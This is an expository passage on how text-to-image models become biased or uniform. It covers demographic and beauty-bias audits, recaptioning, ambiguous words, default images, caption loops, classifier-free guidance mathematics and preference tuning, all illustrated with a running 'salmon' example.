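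The 96.4% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the classifier labelled nearly all of both sets white even though Balestri's direct measurements of skin colour showed that Gemini's faces were noticeably darker than GPT's. Some of that difference was painted-on blush. The split on gender is harder to dismiss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025) found a similar split between two other models, with Qwen drawing every surgeon as a man and FLUX.1-dev drawing 77% of them as women. If the web's captions alone set the defaults, models trained on broadly similar material should lean the same way. The difference must come from something that varies between developers, such as how they select pictures or tune the finished model. Balestri couldn't identify which, having treated both systems as black boxes.

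A plain prompt can also fail to show what a model is able to draw. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (2025), Google's Imagen 4.0 drew ten software engineers from a basic prompt, none of them women, and ten from a more controlled prompt, nine of them women. For chief executives, the controlled prompt went too far, reducing the number of white people from ten out of ten to none. Ten pictures per prompt is a tiny sample, but a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

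Comparisons with real workforces also give mixed results. *BAFIS* (2026) compared several models with German employment statistics and found no overall increase in gender bias. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one model drew a smaller share of men than in the statistics. The bias toward white faces remained with both German and English prompts.

The most recent audit, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), examined how attractive generated faces are by default, which hardly anyone would think to specify. It tested 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, with prompts that never mentioned looks. For all 23 generators with enough rated pictures, American raters found the faces more attractive than photographs of real people, by between 0.34 and 2.06 points on a seven-point scale. Automated scores were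 also higher for faces from prompts for white people than for those from prompts for Black or Nigerian people. A flaw in the scoring software probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the gap between white and Black faces was much smaller when the same software scored real photographs (0.23 standard deviations, against 0.61 for generated faces, on one measure).

Web publishing could explain part of this, since people choose flattering pictures to post and shops hire models. Tuning on users' preferences could explain it too. Alvero and colleagues can't separate the two explanations because releases differ in data, filtering and tuning at once.

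### Writing new captions for old pictures

Developers can't easily change what people publish, but they can replace the captions. This is called recaptioning, and Betker and colleagues at OpenAI tested it before using it for DALL-E 3. They built a captioner, a language model that receives CLIP's encoding of a picture and predicts a text to go with it. Trained on ordinary captions, the captioner tended to leave out details, just as the people who wrote those captions had. The researchers therefore trained one version further on a small set of captions that described only the main subject, and another on a set of long captions that also covered the background, colours, style and any visible text. Then they ran both versions on every picture in the training set. The long caption for the plumbing shop's bathtub described its white finish, the wooden wall behind it, three pendant lights and a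 potted plant.

To test the effect, the researchers trained otherwise identical image models on human captions, short synthetic captions, or long synthetic captions. Training on synthetic captions still used the original human caption 5% of the time. Without some human text, the model might pick up the captioner's quirks, such as always starting with "a", and then work badly on prompts that lacked them. The researchers generated 50,000 pictures from each model and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched their prompts. Both models trained on synthetic captions scored slightly better than the model trained on human captions when prompted with human captions, and much better when prompted with long synthetic ones. Scores rose with the share of synthetic captions used in training, up to the 95% the researchers settled on.

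CLIP is not an independent judge here, because the captioner also works from CLIP's encoding. Still, the results for the finished DALL-E 3 agree with the CLIP scores. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged 70.4% of DALL-E 3's pictures correct on a standard set of difficult prompts, against 49.0% for DALL-E 2 and 46.9% for Stable Diffusion XL. Betker and colleagues warn that DALL-E 3 had many other improvements, so its higher score can't be attributed to better captions alone.

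Training on long captions created a new mismatch, because few people write prompts that long and a model trained on long captions does worse on text unlike them. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 expand each short prompt into a detailed description before passing it to the image model. On the same set of prompts, expansion raised DALL-E 3's score from 70.4% to 81.0%, but Stable Diffusion XL gained only about four points and DALL-E 2 about three. This difference is consistent with the benefit coming largely from matching the prompt to the training captions.

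Recaptioning should reduce reporting bias, because the new captions include obvious details. If the captioner labels yellow pencils "a yellow pencil", users can ask for the colour or change it, because it is no longer an unstated part of "pencil". Recaptioning doesn't change the mix of pictures, however, and the captioner makes its own mistakes. Betker and colleagues found that it often invented the species of plants and birds, and that DALL-E 3 was correspondingly unreliable when asked for a particular species. The captioner was also poor at describing where objects were, and DALL-E 3 inherited that weakness too. A captioner that made the same mistake with fish as with plants and birds might accurately describe a sockeye salmon's scales and the foam around it but call the fish a trout.

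Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to look more like what people type. OpenAI instead made its training captions longer than almost any user's prompt, then used a language model to lengthen the prompts to match. When someone types just "salmon", the language model can specify a fish or a fillet before the image model generates the picture.

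## How the model reads ambiguous and unfamiliar words

If neither the user nor a prompt-rewriting program has specified which meaning of "salmon" to draw, the text encoder and the diffusion model determine it, though neither has a step for choosing a meaning. The picture usually shows only one meaning, but some models have drawn two at once, and an unfamiliar word can produce a picture of something unrelated.

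### From words to regions of the picture

The text encoder produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, which is a whole word or a fragment of one. White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, explain how CLIP, the encoder in both Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, was trained. It received captioned pictures in batches and encoded the pictures and captions separately. In a batch of 100, for example, training rewarded similar vectors for the 100 true pairs and dissimilar vectors for the 9,900 mismatched ones. Nothing in this objective requires one meaning per word. A caption that says only "bat" could belong to a picture of an animal or of a piece of sports equipment, so a vector somewhat close to those of both pictures is a reasonable compromise.

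A token's vector also depends on the other words in the prompt, though in OpenAI's published version of CLIP it depends only on the words before it. "Bat" gets different vectors after "vampire" and after "baseball", but "salmon" at the start of a prompt gets the same vector whether "in the river" or "on a plate" follows. Only the later vectors contain information about the river, so the diffusion model has to combine them with the vector for "salmon".

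Stable Diffusion does this through cross-attention. At each denoising step, the model scores every region of the picture against every token, then turns each region's scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

Suppose one region scores 2 for "salmon", 0 for "in" and 1 for "river". Its weights are then 67%, 9% and 24%, so it takes most of its information from "salmon". Another region, with scores of 0, 0 and 2, takes 79% from "river". Real models repeat this in many layers, with several sets of scores in each. The weights control how much each word matters in each region, but the different meanings of a word don't get separate weights. If the vector for "bat" mixes an animal with a wooden club, a region that gives "bat" a high weight can receive some of both meanings.

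### Drawing both meanings at once

When a prompt contained a word with two meanings, DALL-E 2 often drew both. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, wrote 17 such prompts and generated 12 pictures from each. For "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium", 11 of the 12 pictures showed both kinds of bat. Across all 17 prompts, 80% of the pictures showed both meanings.

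That rate applies to prompts designed to cause the problem. On their own, all the words except "bass" and "date" produced one default meaning. Those two each produced two meanings (for "date", a romantic couple holding the fruit). The researchers usually brought in the second meaning by adding context that suited it. "Fan" alone produced a cooling device, but "a fan at a hot sports event" produced both the device and a supporter in all 12 pictures. More specific wording mostly solved the problem. For example, "a fruit bat is flying over a stadium" produced only the animal.

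Words also affected objects they didn't describe. "A fish and a gold ingot" always produced a golden fish, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. When a prompt placed "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird" beside a construction site, DALL-E 2 drew construction cranes as well as the bird. The prompt didn't include the word "crane", so the confusion can't come only from how the software handles that word. The description of the bird apparently activated something that both kinds of crane share.

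White and Cotterell proposed a mechanism for the double meanings. They couldn't inspect DALL-E 2, so they used Stable Diffusion, which shows the effect less often. In one experiment, they averaged the CLIP encodings of two prompts and gave the average to the diffusion model. For "dog" and "lake", 16 of 30 pictures contained both. Across all the pairs they reported, 41.5% of pictures contained both things, and most of the rest contained one or the other. They reported only pairs that had worked, so this isn't a general rate. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal instead, perhaps because CLIP encodes similar things in similar ways.

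They then looked for separate meanings inside the vector for a single word. They wrote matching prompts such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker", and compared the vectors for "bat". From the differences, they estimated one direction for the animal and another for the club. When they removed an ambiguous vector's component along the unwanted direction and added the wanted one, the pictures shifted towards the wanted meaning. This suggests that the encoding is roughly a sum:

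vector for "bat" ≈ animal part + sports part + everything else

A translation program might hold the same mixture of meanings, but it has to output one French word for "bat", and the rest of its sentence follows from that choice. White and Cotterell argue that a diffusion model never has to choose, because it outputs estimates of noise.

Even when an encoding mixes two meanings, an ideal diffusion model would usually depict only one, as it did with fillets and live fish earlier, because the training data contain nothing in between. So a mixed encoding puts both kinds of bat in a picture only if the model also overestimates how likely such pictures are. This can easily happen when a prompt combines baseball with flight, since few training captions do.

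### Newer models and translated prompts

Those experiments are now out of date. In *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025), Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues tested eleven later open models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux 1, on 171 words with several unrelated meanings. They generated 50 pictures per word from each model, about 94,000 in all, and paid people to mark which meanings they saw in each picture. About 95% of the pictures showed at most one meaning.

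This is less of an improvement than it seems, because the prompts were single words, and DALL-E 2 also drew one meaning for most single words. "Date" is the only single-word prompt for which both studies give a count. DALL-E 2 drew both meanings in 7 of 12 pictures, and the newer models did so in 6.9% of theirs. But another 44% of the newer models' pictures showed none of the listed meanings.

Better text encoders also seem an unlikely explanation. PixArt-Alpha uses T5, a language model trained on text alone, instead of CLIP, and it drew more than one meaning 5.5% of the time, about the same as the whole group. Rassin and colleagues had suspected that larger models are more prone to doubling, and White and Cotterell thought their mechanism could explain why, but Kaskov and colleagues found no correlation between doubling and the size of either the text or the image component.

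A picture that shows only one meaning of an ambiguous word may still show the wrong one. The newer models often drew Batman for "bat" and the cartoon character Stitch for "stitch", which does not help someone who wanted a row of sewing.

Translation can make a clear prompt ambiguous. The Russian word *svidanie* means a meeting, often a romantic one, but its English translation, "date", can also mean a fruit. Kaskov and colleagues translated short Russian prompts for 37 meanings of 17 English words and gave the translations to Playground 2.5. Half the pictures showed a meaning the Russian prompt had ruled out. The information lost in translation predicts about that error rate. If 37 meanings are reduced to 17 English words and the model draws one meaning per picture, it can match the original on average only 17 times in 37, so it would be wrong 54% of the time, whichever meanings it draws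 and however good its encoder is.

None of these studies covers a word like "salmon", which can mean an animal or its meat. Kaskov and colleagues excluded words whose meanings are variations on one concept, because the pictures are hard to tell apart. Fish and fillets probably have similar encodings, more like "cat" and "dog" than "dog" and "lake", so mixing them might produce a hybrid. This could be another explanation for a fillet on foaming water, with the object from the food and the setting from the animal, but it is just as speculative.

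### Words the model barely knows

In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied what the commercial generator Midjourney draws when it doesn't recognise a word. They define default images as pictures that closely resemble each other despite coming from many unrelated prompts.

They wrote 130 prompts that people might type but that Midjourney probably wouldn't recognise. These included invented names such as "Kirk Kirkson", garbled words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, and ordinary words in Finnish and Tagalog. They used a public search tool for 5.8 billion captioned pictures to choose prompts that were rare or missing in typical training data. They generated four pictures per prompt with Midjourney 6.1, always from the same random seed, the number that fixes the starting noise. Two of the researchers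 then grouped the 520 pictures by eye and found ten recurring images. One, which they named "Lady-Birdhead", was a portrait of a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

Adding a style to an unrecognised word changed the look of the picture but not its subject. *Kinkku*, Finnish for ham, produced the same default subject whether the prompt specified a cubist picture or an oil painting. When a longer prompt also contained familiar words, Midjourney drew those instead of the default subject.

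To see whether this happens in ordinary use, the researchers collected 189,432 short prompts from Midjourney's public chat channels and the four pictures generated for each, 757,728 pictures in all. They used CLIP to group pictures that looked alike. They discarded any group where at least half the prompts shared a word, or where the prompts had similar meanings, as measured with a language model. This left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 pictures, a little under 5% of the total.

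That percentage depends heavily on the filters, which the researchers chose after inspecting more than 100 versions of the grouping. They warn against treating it as the rate on Midjourney as a whole. It may also include ordinary successes. Over half the prompts were apparently not in English, but the language model was trained mainly on English, so it could have treated "dog" and the Italian *cane* as unrelated. None of the ten images from the manual experiment turned up, which the researchers expected because users' pictures start from random seeds.

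The seed, which sets the starting noise, may partly explain why different unfamiliar words produce similar pictures. If a prompt contains no information the model can use, an ideal model would return a random draw from everything it learned, perhaps a car park or a birthday cake. Two such prompts should therefore give similar pictures when they start from the same noise. When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed, the same prompt gave a different default image, though with some of the same motifs. An unknown word therefore explains why the picture is irrelevant, and a fixed seed explains some of the repetition, but neither explains why portraits and floating islands keep returning when the seeds vary. Guidance or tuning for attractive pictures might, but Midjourney's internal workings aren't public.

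Simonen and colleagues also asked 48 people to rate their satisfaction with four pictures from 1 to 7. Each picture was shown with a prompt. For two of the pictures, the researchers had secretly replaced part of the prompt with a nonsense word before generating the image.

| Picture | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Generated from the prompt shown | 4.6 |
| "Raven" replaced by a nonsense word | 4.9 |
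| "Leaves and flowers" replaced by a nonsense word | 2.6 |
| Default image from an unrecognised prompt | 2.4 |

People disliked the full default image, but they rated the picture with the missing raven slightly higher than the one that used its whole prompt. The researchers note that the picture without the raven looked almost as if one could be there. Each condition had only one picture, so the ratings also reflect how much people liked that particular image. Still, the ratings suggest that users may not notice when a model has ignored a word if the rest of the picture fits.

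### Could the fillet be a default image?

The salmon fillet was probably not a default image in the strict sense, because a default image has nothing to do with its prompt and the fillet clearly has something to do with salmon. A partial failure is more plausible. If the Japanese characters reached Stable Diffusion untranslated, their fragments may have conveyed something about *sāmon* but nothing about a video game. The model would then have drawn the part it recognised, as Midjourney did with mixed prompts, and the setting need not have come from the prompt.

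The evidence for this is indirect, since Simonen and colleagues tested neither Japanese nor Stable Diffusion. A direct test would be easy to run, but nobody appears to have published one. Someone could give the August 2022 version of Stable Diffusion the Japanese name, the English phrase "salmon run" and some unrelated Japanese game titles, and generate a hundred pictures from each. If only the Japanese name produced fillets, the word would be the likely cause. If the unrelated titles also produced foaming water, the water would look like a default.

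### A loop of pictures and captions

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, found a different way that generic pictures arise. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that can describe images, produced a description of up to 50 words, which became the next prompt. The researchers combined 100 very different starting prompts with seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's wording, and ran each of the 700 combinations for 100 rounds.

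One run began with a prime minister poring over strategy documents. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended with stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals or city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues, who call the results "visual elevator music", sorted the 700 final descriptions by similarity and settled on 12 groups.

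Their abstract calls the endpoints "nearly identical", which seems too strong. The sorting method will divide any collection into groups, and some of the groups were as broad as "domestic scenes and food imagery". But many of the final pictures repeat specific motifs, such as a lone tree or a room with three tall windows, that have no obvious connection to the starting prompts.

In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer*, Hintze attributes the drift largely to the training data, because the models learned from what people photograph. But the data can't be the whole explanation. If both models had learned the same captioned pictures perfectly, alternating between them would be Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical procedure that, run for long enough, produces each kind of picture as often as it appears in the data. The endpoints of many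 runs would then be as varied as the data, with many lighthouses only if the data had many. For the endpoints to be less varied, at least one of the models must exaggerate common features or lose less common ones.

The loop is weak evidence about a single request, because small losses add up over many rounds. If each round kept an unusual detail 95% of the time, one request would lose it only one time in twenty, but after 100 rounds the detail would remain in only 0.6% of runs. Hintze and colleagues also left the first picture, the only one that corresponds to an ordinary request, out of their analysis of the drift because their starting prompts were too elaborate to recover from an image.

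*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) describes a similar loop in which consecutive pictures were mostly alike from the second round on. The largest changes may therefore come early, but similarity between consecutive pictures doesn't show that they are generic.

The captioner may also matter more than the image generator. Hintze and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of four generators and four captioners. The choice of captioner accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed between rounds, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. These figures measure the size of each change, not where the runs ended up. They also don't rule out a bias shared by all four generators. In the main experiment, LLaVA was instructed to describe every picture in "vivid, artistic terms", which could push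 a plain room towards a palace. Stable Diffusion XL ran with guidance at its default strength of 7.5.

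## How guidance favours some depictions

Most diffusion models use classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the prompt's effect at every denoising step. This makes pictures clearer and more faithful to the prompt, but it also means they are drawn from a somewhat different conditional distribution than the one the model learned. Guidance can therefore change how often each depiction appears, even if the model learned the right proportions.

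### Two predictions at every step

Ho and Salimans introduced the method in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), using labelled photographs from ImageNet. During training, they replaced a random share of the labels with an empty one, so the same network learned to remove noise with and without a label. Replacing 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, but replacing half worked worse. Text-to-image models do the same with captions.

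When someone requests a picture, the software runs the model twice at each step on the same noisy image, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. It then combines the two predictions:

v = γ · v(with prompt) + (1 − γ) · v(without prompt)

Here v is the noise estimate or, in many newer models, a direction between noise and picture, and γ is the guidance strength. At γ = 1, the prediction without the prompt cancels out, leaving ordinary sampling. Above 1, the result goes past the prediction with the prompt. For example, if the model predicts 0.1 without the prompt and 0.2 with it, a strength of 7.5 gives 0.85.

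The name "classifier-free guidance" refers to an older method, classifier guidance, which steered the sampler with a separate program trained to recognise what noisy pictures show. Ho and Salimans wondered whether that method improved the pictures or only raised their scores from the similar programs researchers use to evaluate them. Their version has no classifier, and it affected the scores in much the same way.

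### Clearer pictures, less variety

Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 pictures at each of many guidance strengths. Some of their results for 128-by-128-pixel pictures are below. FID measures distance from real pictures and gets worse when variety disappears. The Inception score is higher when a classifier can easily recognise what each picture shows.

| Guidance strength (γ) | FID (lower is better) | Inception score (higher is better) |
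|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improved both scores. More guidance made the pictures easier to recognise but less like the real collection, and strong guidance also oversaturated their colours. Ho and Salimans warned that the loss of variety could do harm where the data already underrepresents something.

Developers accept this drawback because text-to-image models tend to do badly without guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) say in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* that even large models produce incoherent pictures that don't follow the prompt when guidance isn't used.

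Bradley and Nakkiran suggest two reasons why guidance helps, and think both probably apply. Many web pictures are cluttered, so people may prefer something tidier than a faithful copy of the data. Guidance may also keep the sampler away from pictures that the model has learned badly. In a small example, they trained a network on data with one dominant cluster, and it was accurate near that cluster but poor elsewhere. With guidance at γ = 3, nearly all samples gathered around the cluster, so the errors elsewhere mattered less. If large models behave like this, guidance hides their mistakes partly by making them produce fewer unusual pictures.

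### The simple account

People often explain guidance as sampling from this density, rescaled so that the total probability is 1:

p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ)

Here p(x) is the distribution of training pictures regardless of caption. By Bayes' rule, the density is proportional to p(x) · p(c | x)^γ, where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x has caption c. The density therefore favours pictures from which caption c would be easy to guess.

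In the running example, suppose the caption "salmon in the river" changes only the ratio of fillets to live fish, and doesn't affect which fillet pictures or fish pictures turn up. The odds of a fillet are then

guided odds = captioned odds × (captioned odds ÷ background odds)^(γ−1)

The captioned odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The background odds are the ratio of fillets to live salmon among all training pictures. If the two are equally common there, the guided odds at γ = 7.5 are 1.5^7.5, or about 21 to 1, so guidance turns a 60/40 split into roughly 95/5. Different background odds give very different results.

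| Background split (fillets / live fish) | Fillets at γ = 1 | Fillets at γ = 3 | Fillets at γ = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 60 | 60% | 88% | 99.7% |
| 50 / 50 | 60% | 77% | 95% |
| 60 / 40 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 70 / 30 | 60% | 38% | 8% |
| 80 / 20 | 60% | 17% | 0.3% |

Guidance amplifies whatever is more common in pictures with the caption than in pictures overall. If the caption doesn't change the ratio between two kinds of picture, neither does guidance. If fillets make up 80% of all salmon pictures but only 60% of those captioned "salmon in the river", and the rest show live fish, the caption raises the share of live fish from 20% to 40%. Guidance then raises it to nearly 100%.

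This may be why people who tried the prompt from the joke got live fish. Food photographs could easily outnumber photographs of live salmon on the web, but "in the river" shifts the odds strongly towards the animal. Guidance should have less effect on the prompt "salmon" alone, because that word appears in captions for both kinds of photograph, so its ratio of food to live fish is probably close to the background's.

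With an even background, though, guidance could produce the uniformity that training alone doesn't explain. If guidance raised the share of fillets to 95%, a user who asked for four pictures would get four fillets 83% of the time, compared with 13% without guidance.

At γ = 7.5, the formula predicts few intermediate results, yet they do occur. Gupta and Brown used that strength in their study of occupations, and women made up as many as 18% of the scientists. If half the people in the background were women, the formula would give 18% only if women made up about 45% of the people captioned as scientists. With a background of 30% women, the captioned share would have to be about 28%. So either the captions barely shifted the background ratio, or the formula overstates the effect of guidance in real models.

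### What guided sampling does instead

Guided sampling doesn't draw from that density. *What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) explains that sampling from it would require combining the distributions with and without the caption, then adding noise. The guided prediction instead corresponds to adding noise to each distribution before combining them. Once there is any noise, the two orders give different results, and the differences accumulate over the steps.

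Bradley and Nakkiran analysed a case where every distribution is a bell curve. The data has a variance of 2 without the caption and 1 with it. At γ = 7.5, the density in the simple account has a variance of 0.24. A guided sampler that adds fresh noise at each step gives 0.14, and one that adds none gives 0.011. The standard deviation in that last case is about a tenth of the captioned data's, so the simple account can greatly understate the loss of variety. They add that the two samplers seem to behave similarly in practice, which their theory doesn't explain.

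Chidambaram and colleagues proved that when two categories of data don't overlap, strong guidance pushes samples to the edge of their category, as far as possible from the other one. They call these extreme examples "archetypes". The simple account predicts no effect here at any guidance strength, because every example in a category has the same probability of carrying that category's label, so raising this probability to a power changes nothing. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) describes how classifier guidance similarly pushes samples away from the region where the classifier is uncertain.

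The same analysis explains why pictures become distorted when guidance is too strong. The sampler first overshoots the edge of the category and then comes back. Beyond that edge the model had little training data, and even a small error in its predictions can stop the sampler from returning.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact result for samplers without fresh noise. It is the density from the simple account multiplied by

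exp(−½ · γ(γ − 1) · D(x))

D(x) adds up the squared difference the prompt makes along the sampler's whole path to picture x, with weights that depend on the noise level. Pictures become less likely if their paths cross regions where the prompt makes a large difference. Because D depends on the whole path, the 60/40 split alone is not enough to calculate a depiction's share.

The toy example represents each picture by one number (+1 for fillets, −1 for live fish), so every path is easy to follow. With an even background and γ = 7.5, every starting value above about −1.6 ends as a fillet, whereas without guidance the threshold is −0.25. About 94% of the pictures are then fillets, close to the simple account's 95%, so the correction hardly changes the ratio here. But each depiction is a single point, so the example can't show loss of variety within a depiction.

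Jin, Shi and Gu (2025) explain how the ratio shifts in *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models*. While the picture is very noisy, guidance exaggerates the pull towards the weighted average of all the depictions. In the toy example, the average of 0.2 becomes 1.5, which is beyond the fillets at 1. When the depictions separate, there is still a region where every path leads to the rarer one, whatever the guidance strength, but few paths are in that region by then. Near the end, guidance draws together the paths within each depiction, so the details vary less too.

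Their experiments on image models fit this account. Strong guidance at the beginning reduced the overall variety, while very strong guidance near the end made the fine details almost identical. In their theory, guidance always favours the more common depiction because they assume that the distribution without a caption is a single bell curve that favours neither fillets nor fish. The theory therefore doesn't cover a background like the 80/20 one in the table.

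### The picture that grows from zero noise

Pfrommer and colleagues also represent the distribution without a caption as a single bell curve. They argue that this is realistic because models draw much worse pictures without a prompt, so their unprompted predictions probably only roughly approximate the data. In the theory, the captioned pictures form several clusters, all equally far from a common centre. Each cluster is a bell curve with the same shape as the unprompted one.

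These assumptions give an exact formula for the guided distribution, with two effects. Guidance magnifies the features that distinguish each cluster, moving it γ times as far from the centre. It also gives every picture a weight proportional to

exp(−(γ − 1)/(2γ) · d²)

where d is the distance from zero of the starting noise that leads to that picture. The weight is greatest for the picture that grows from a start of exactly zero, so samples gather around this central picture. The fraction (γ − 1)/(2γ) is 0 without guidance, 0.43 at γ = 7.5, and never reaches 0.5. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore conclude that the collapse is bounded. However strong the guidance is, the weight can't be narrower than the clusters' own original bell curve.

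This limit doesn't guarantee a rare depiction any particular share. When each picture is represented by one number and the pictures form two well-separated clusters in a 60/40 ratio, their formula gives about 76% fillets at γ = 7.5. That is well below the 94% in the earlier toy example, where the unprompted predictions were perfect, and might help explain why real models produce intermediate results. But the share keeps rising with γ, to 81% at γ = 12 and above 99% at γ = 100.

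Pfrommer and colleagues tested the theory on Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLUX.2-klein-base-9B (an open text-to-image model) and two ImageNet models they trained themselves. They grouped the pictures generated for each prompt or category into clusters and compared them across guidance strengths. As guidance increased, the clusters moved along the predicted axes, with no net movement along randomly chosen axes.

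Finding the central picture was harder. Starting from exactly zero often produced flat or striped images, because the models had not been trained on such an input. The researchers instead took ordinary random noise and removed its coarse pattern, which normally determines the layout, leaving only the fine grain. This produced mostly normal, centred compositions.

They then checked whether guidance favours the version shown in the central picture. They wrote 54 prompts, each with two plausible versions, such as an animal facing left or right, or a flower in one of two colours. They kept the 29 prompts for which FLUX drew both versions reasonably often without guidance. For each prompt, they generated pictures from the same 512 starting noises at guidance strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12, and used a model that can read images to sort the results. To identify the central version, they generated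 eight pictures at γ = 12 from noise without its coarse pattern, and made a prediction only if all eight showed the same version.

For prompts that began with a nearly even split, the central version's share grew as guidance increased, but the other version still appeared at γ = 12. The main chart shows only the five prompts with the largest increases among those starting below 60%, so it doesn't measure the average effect.

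The test is also less specific to their theory than it looks, because the eight pictures were made with guidance too. If strong guidance favoured one version for any reason, both those eight pictures and the ordinary ones would tend to show it. Under the simple account, a nearly even split also becomes lopsided, going from 52/48 to about 65/35 at γ = 7.5 with an even background. The experiment shows that guidance can change how often a real model produces each of two versions, but it is weaker evidence that the central picture causes the change.

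Pfrommer and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to assume all the bell curves have the same shape, since pictures generated without a prompt should vary much more than pictures generated with one. Their theory also assumes that the model has learned its distributions perfectly. They add that the theory may stop applying if models get better at generating pictures without a prompt.

### Models with guidance built in

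Guidance is still common. Jiang and Ma call it the default mechanism for conditional generation in diffusion models, and Pfrommer and colleagues note that it is also standard in image generators that produce a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. Those generators can therefore have this source of uniformity too.

Running the model twice per step roughly doubles the computation, so developers often train a second network to reproduce the guided predictions in one pass, a method called distillation. Tang, Bao and colleagues (2025) report in *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* that Black Forest Labs, which makes FLUX, and Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, had both released distilled versions by 2024. These models receive the guidance strength as an extra input. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that a distilled model inherits any skew that guidance introduced,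 although it no longer combines two predictions. Outsiders can't check whether the developers of closed systems such as Midjourney use guidance, distil it or do without it.

Tang and colleagues' method skips the second network and adds the exaggerated difference to the training target. Without guidance, one of their models had an FID of 8.61 on ImageNet. Guidance improved this to 2.06, and their method improved it to 1.34. Recall, which measures how much of the real pictures' variety the generated ones cover, was 0.67 without guidance, 0.59 with guidance and 0.65 with their method. Much of the variety lost under guidance therefore did not have to be lost to get clearer pictures, at least in a model that generates pictures from a fixed list of categories.

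## How training on human ratings narrows the output

Preference tuning changes the model itself, whereas guidance acts only while the model generates a picture. After likelihood training, developers train the model further to produce pictures that people, or a program that predicts their ratings, score highly. This can make pictures more attractive and more faithful to their prompts, but also more alike.

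### From comparisons to scores

Tuning usually starts with people comparing pictures. Each rater sees a prompt with two pictures and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any picture and its prompt a single score. In the usual version, the difference between two scores predicts how people will choose:

chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

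Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 0.2 predicts that 55% of raters will pick A, and a lead of 1 predicts 73%.

The generator then trains on the scores. A popular way to do this is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which researchers first developed for language models. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers related to Flow-GRPO, the first successful version for image generators. For each prompt, the software generates a group of pictures, scores them and calculates

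advantage = (picture's score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and pictures with a negative one less likely. Scores of 10, 8, 8 and 6 give advantages of about 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Scores of 8.01, 8, 8 and 7.99 give the same advantages, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores. A small but consistent difference in taste can therefore change the model about as much as a large one.

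Image generators can also be tuned on scores that don't come from human ratings. When the score measures how well a picture matches the request, tuning can bring pictures closer to what was asked for. Liu and colleagues report that the tuning method Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain what the prompt asked for, from 63% to 95%.

### What the penalty preserves

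A generator that only chased high scores could drift into strange pictures that happen to fool the reward model. Developers often add a penalty for leaving the original model. Write p(x | c) for the original model's distribution, q(x | c) for the tuned model's, and r(x, c) for the reward. Tuning then tries to maximise

average of r(x, c) − β · average of [log q(x | c) − log p(x | c)]

Both averages are over the tuned model's own pictures. The second is a KL divergence, and β sets how much it counts.

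The best possible q follows in a few lines. Multiply each p(x | c) by exp(r(x, c)/β), and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1. This gives a new distribution:

q*(x | c) = p(x | c) · exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z

Substituting it into the objective leaves β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between q and q*. The first term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when q equals q*. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) gives the same formula in its review of earlier work on language models.

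So the ideal tuned model is the original one with every picture reweighted by its score. In the running example of 60% fillets and 40% live fish, suppose all fillet pictures share one score and all fish pictures share another. The odds of a fillet become

tuned odds = 1.5 × exp(fillets' lead in score / β)

If raters are indifferent, the split stays at 60/40. The table shows what happens if 55% of them prefer the fillets, a lead of 0.2.

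| Penalty strength (β) | Fillets after tuning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

A slight majority preference among raters can lead to nearly uniform output if the KL penalty is weak. The penalty can't prevent this on its own because it is averaged over the model's own pictures, so it is only 0.511β even when the model stops producing live fish altogether.

The formula can also fix the salmon problem, because ratings help or hurt depending on what raters prefer. For the prompt "salmon in the river", raters would presumably prefer live fish by a wide margin, and tuning would then move the model away from the fillets that dominate the invented data.

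### When raters favour the familiar

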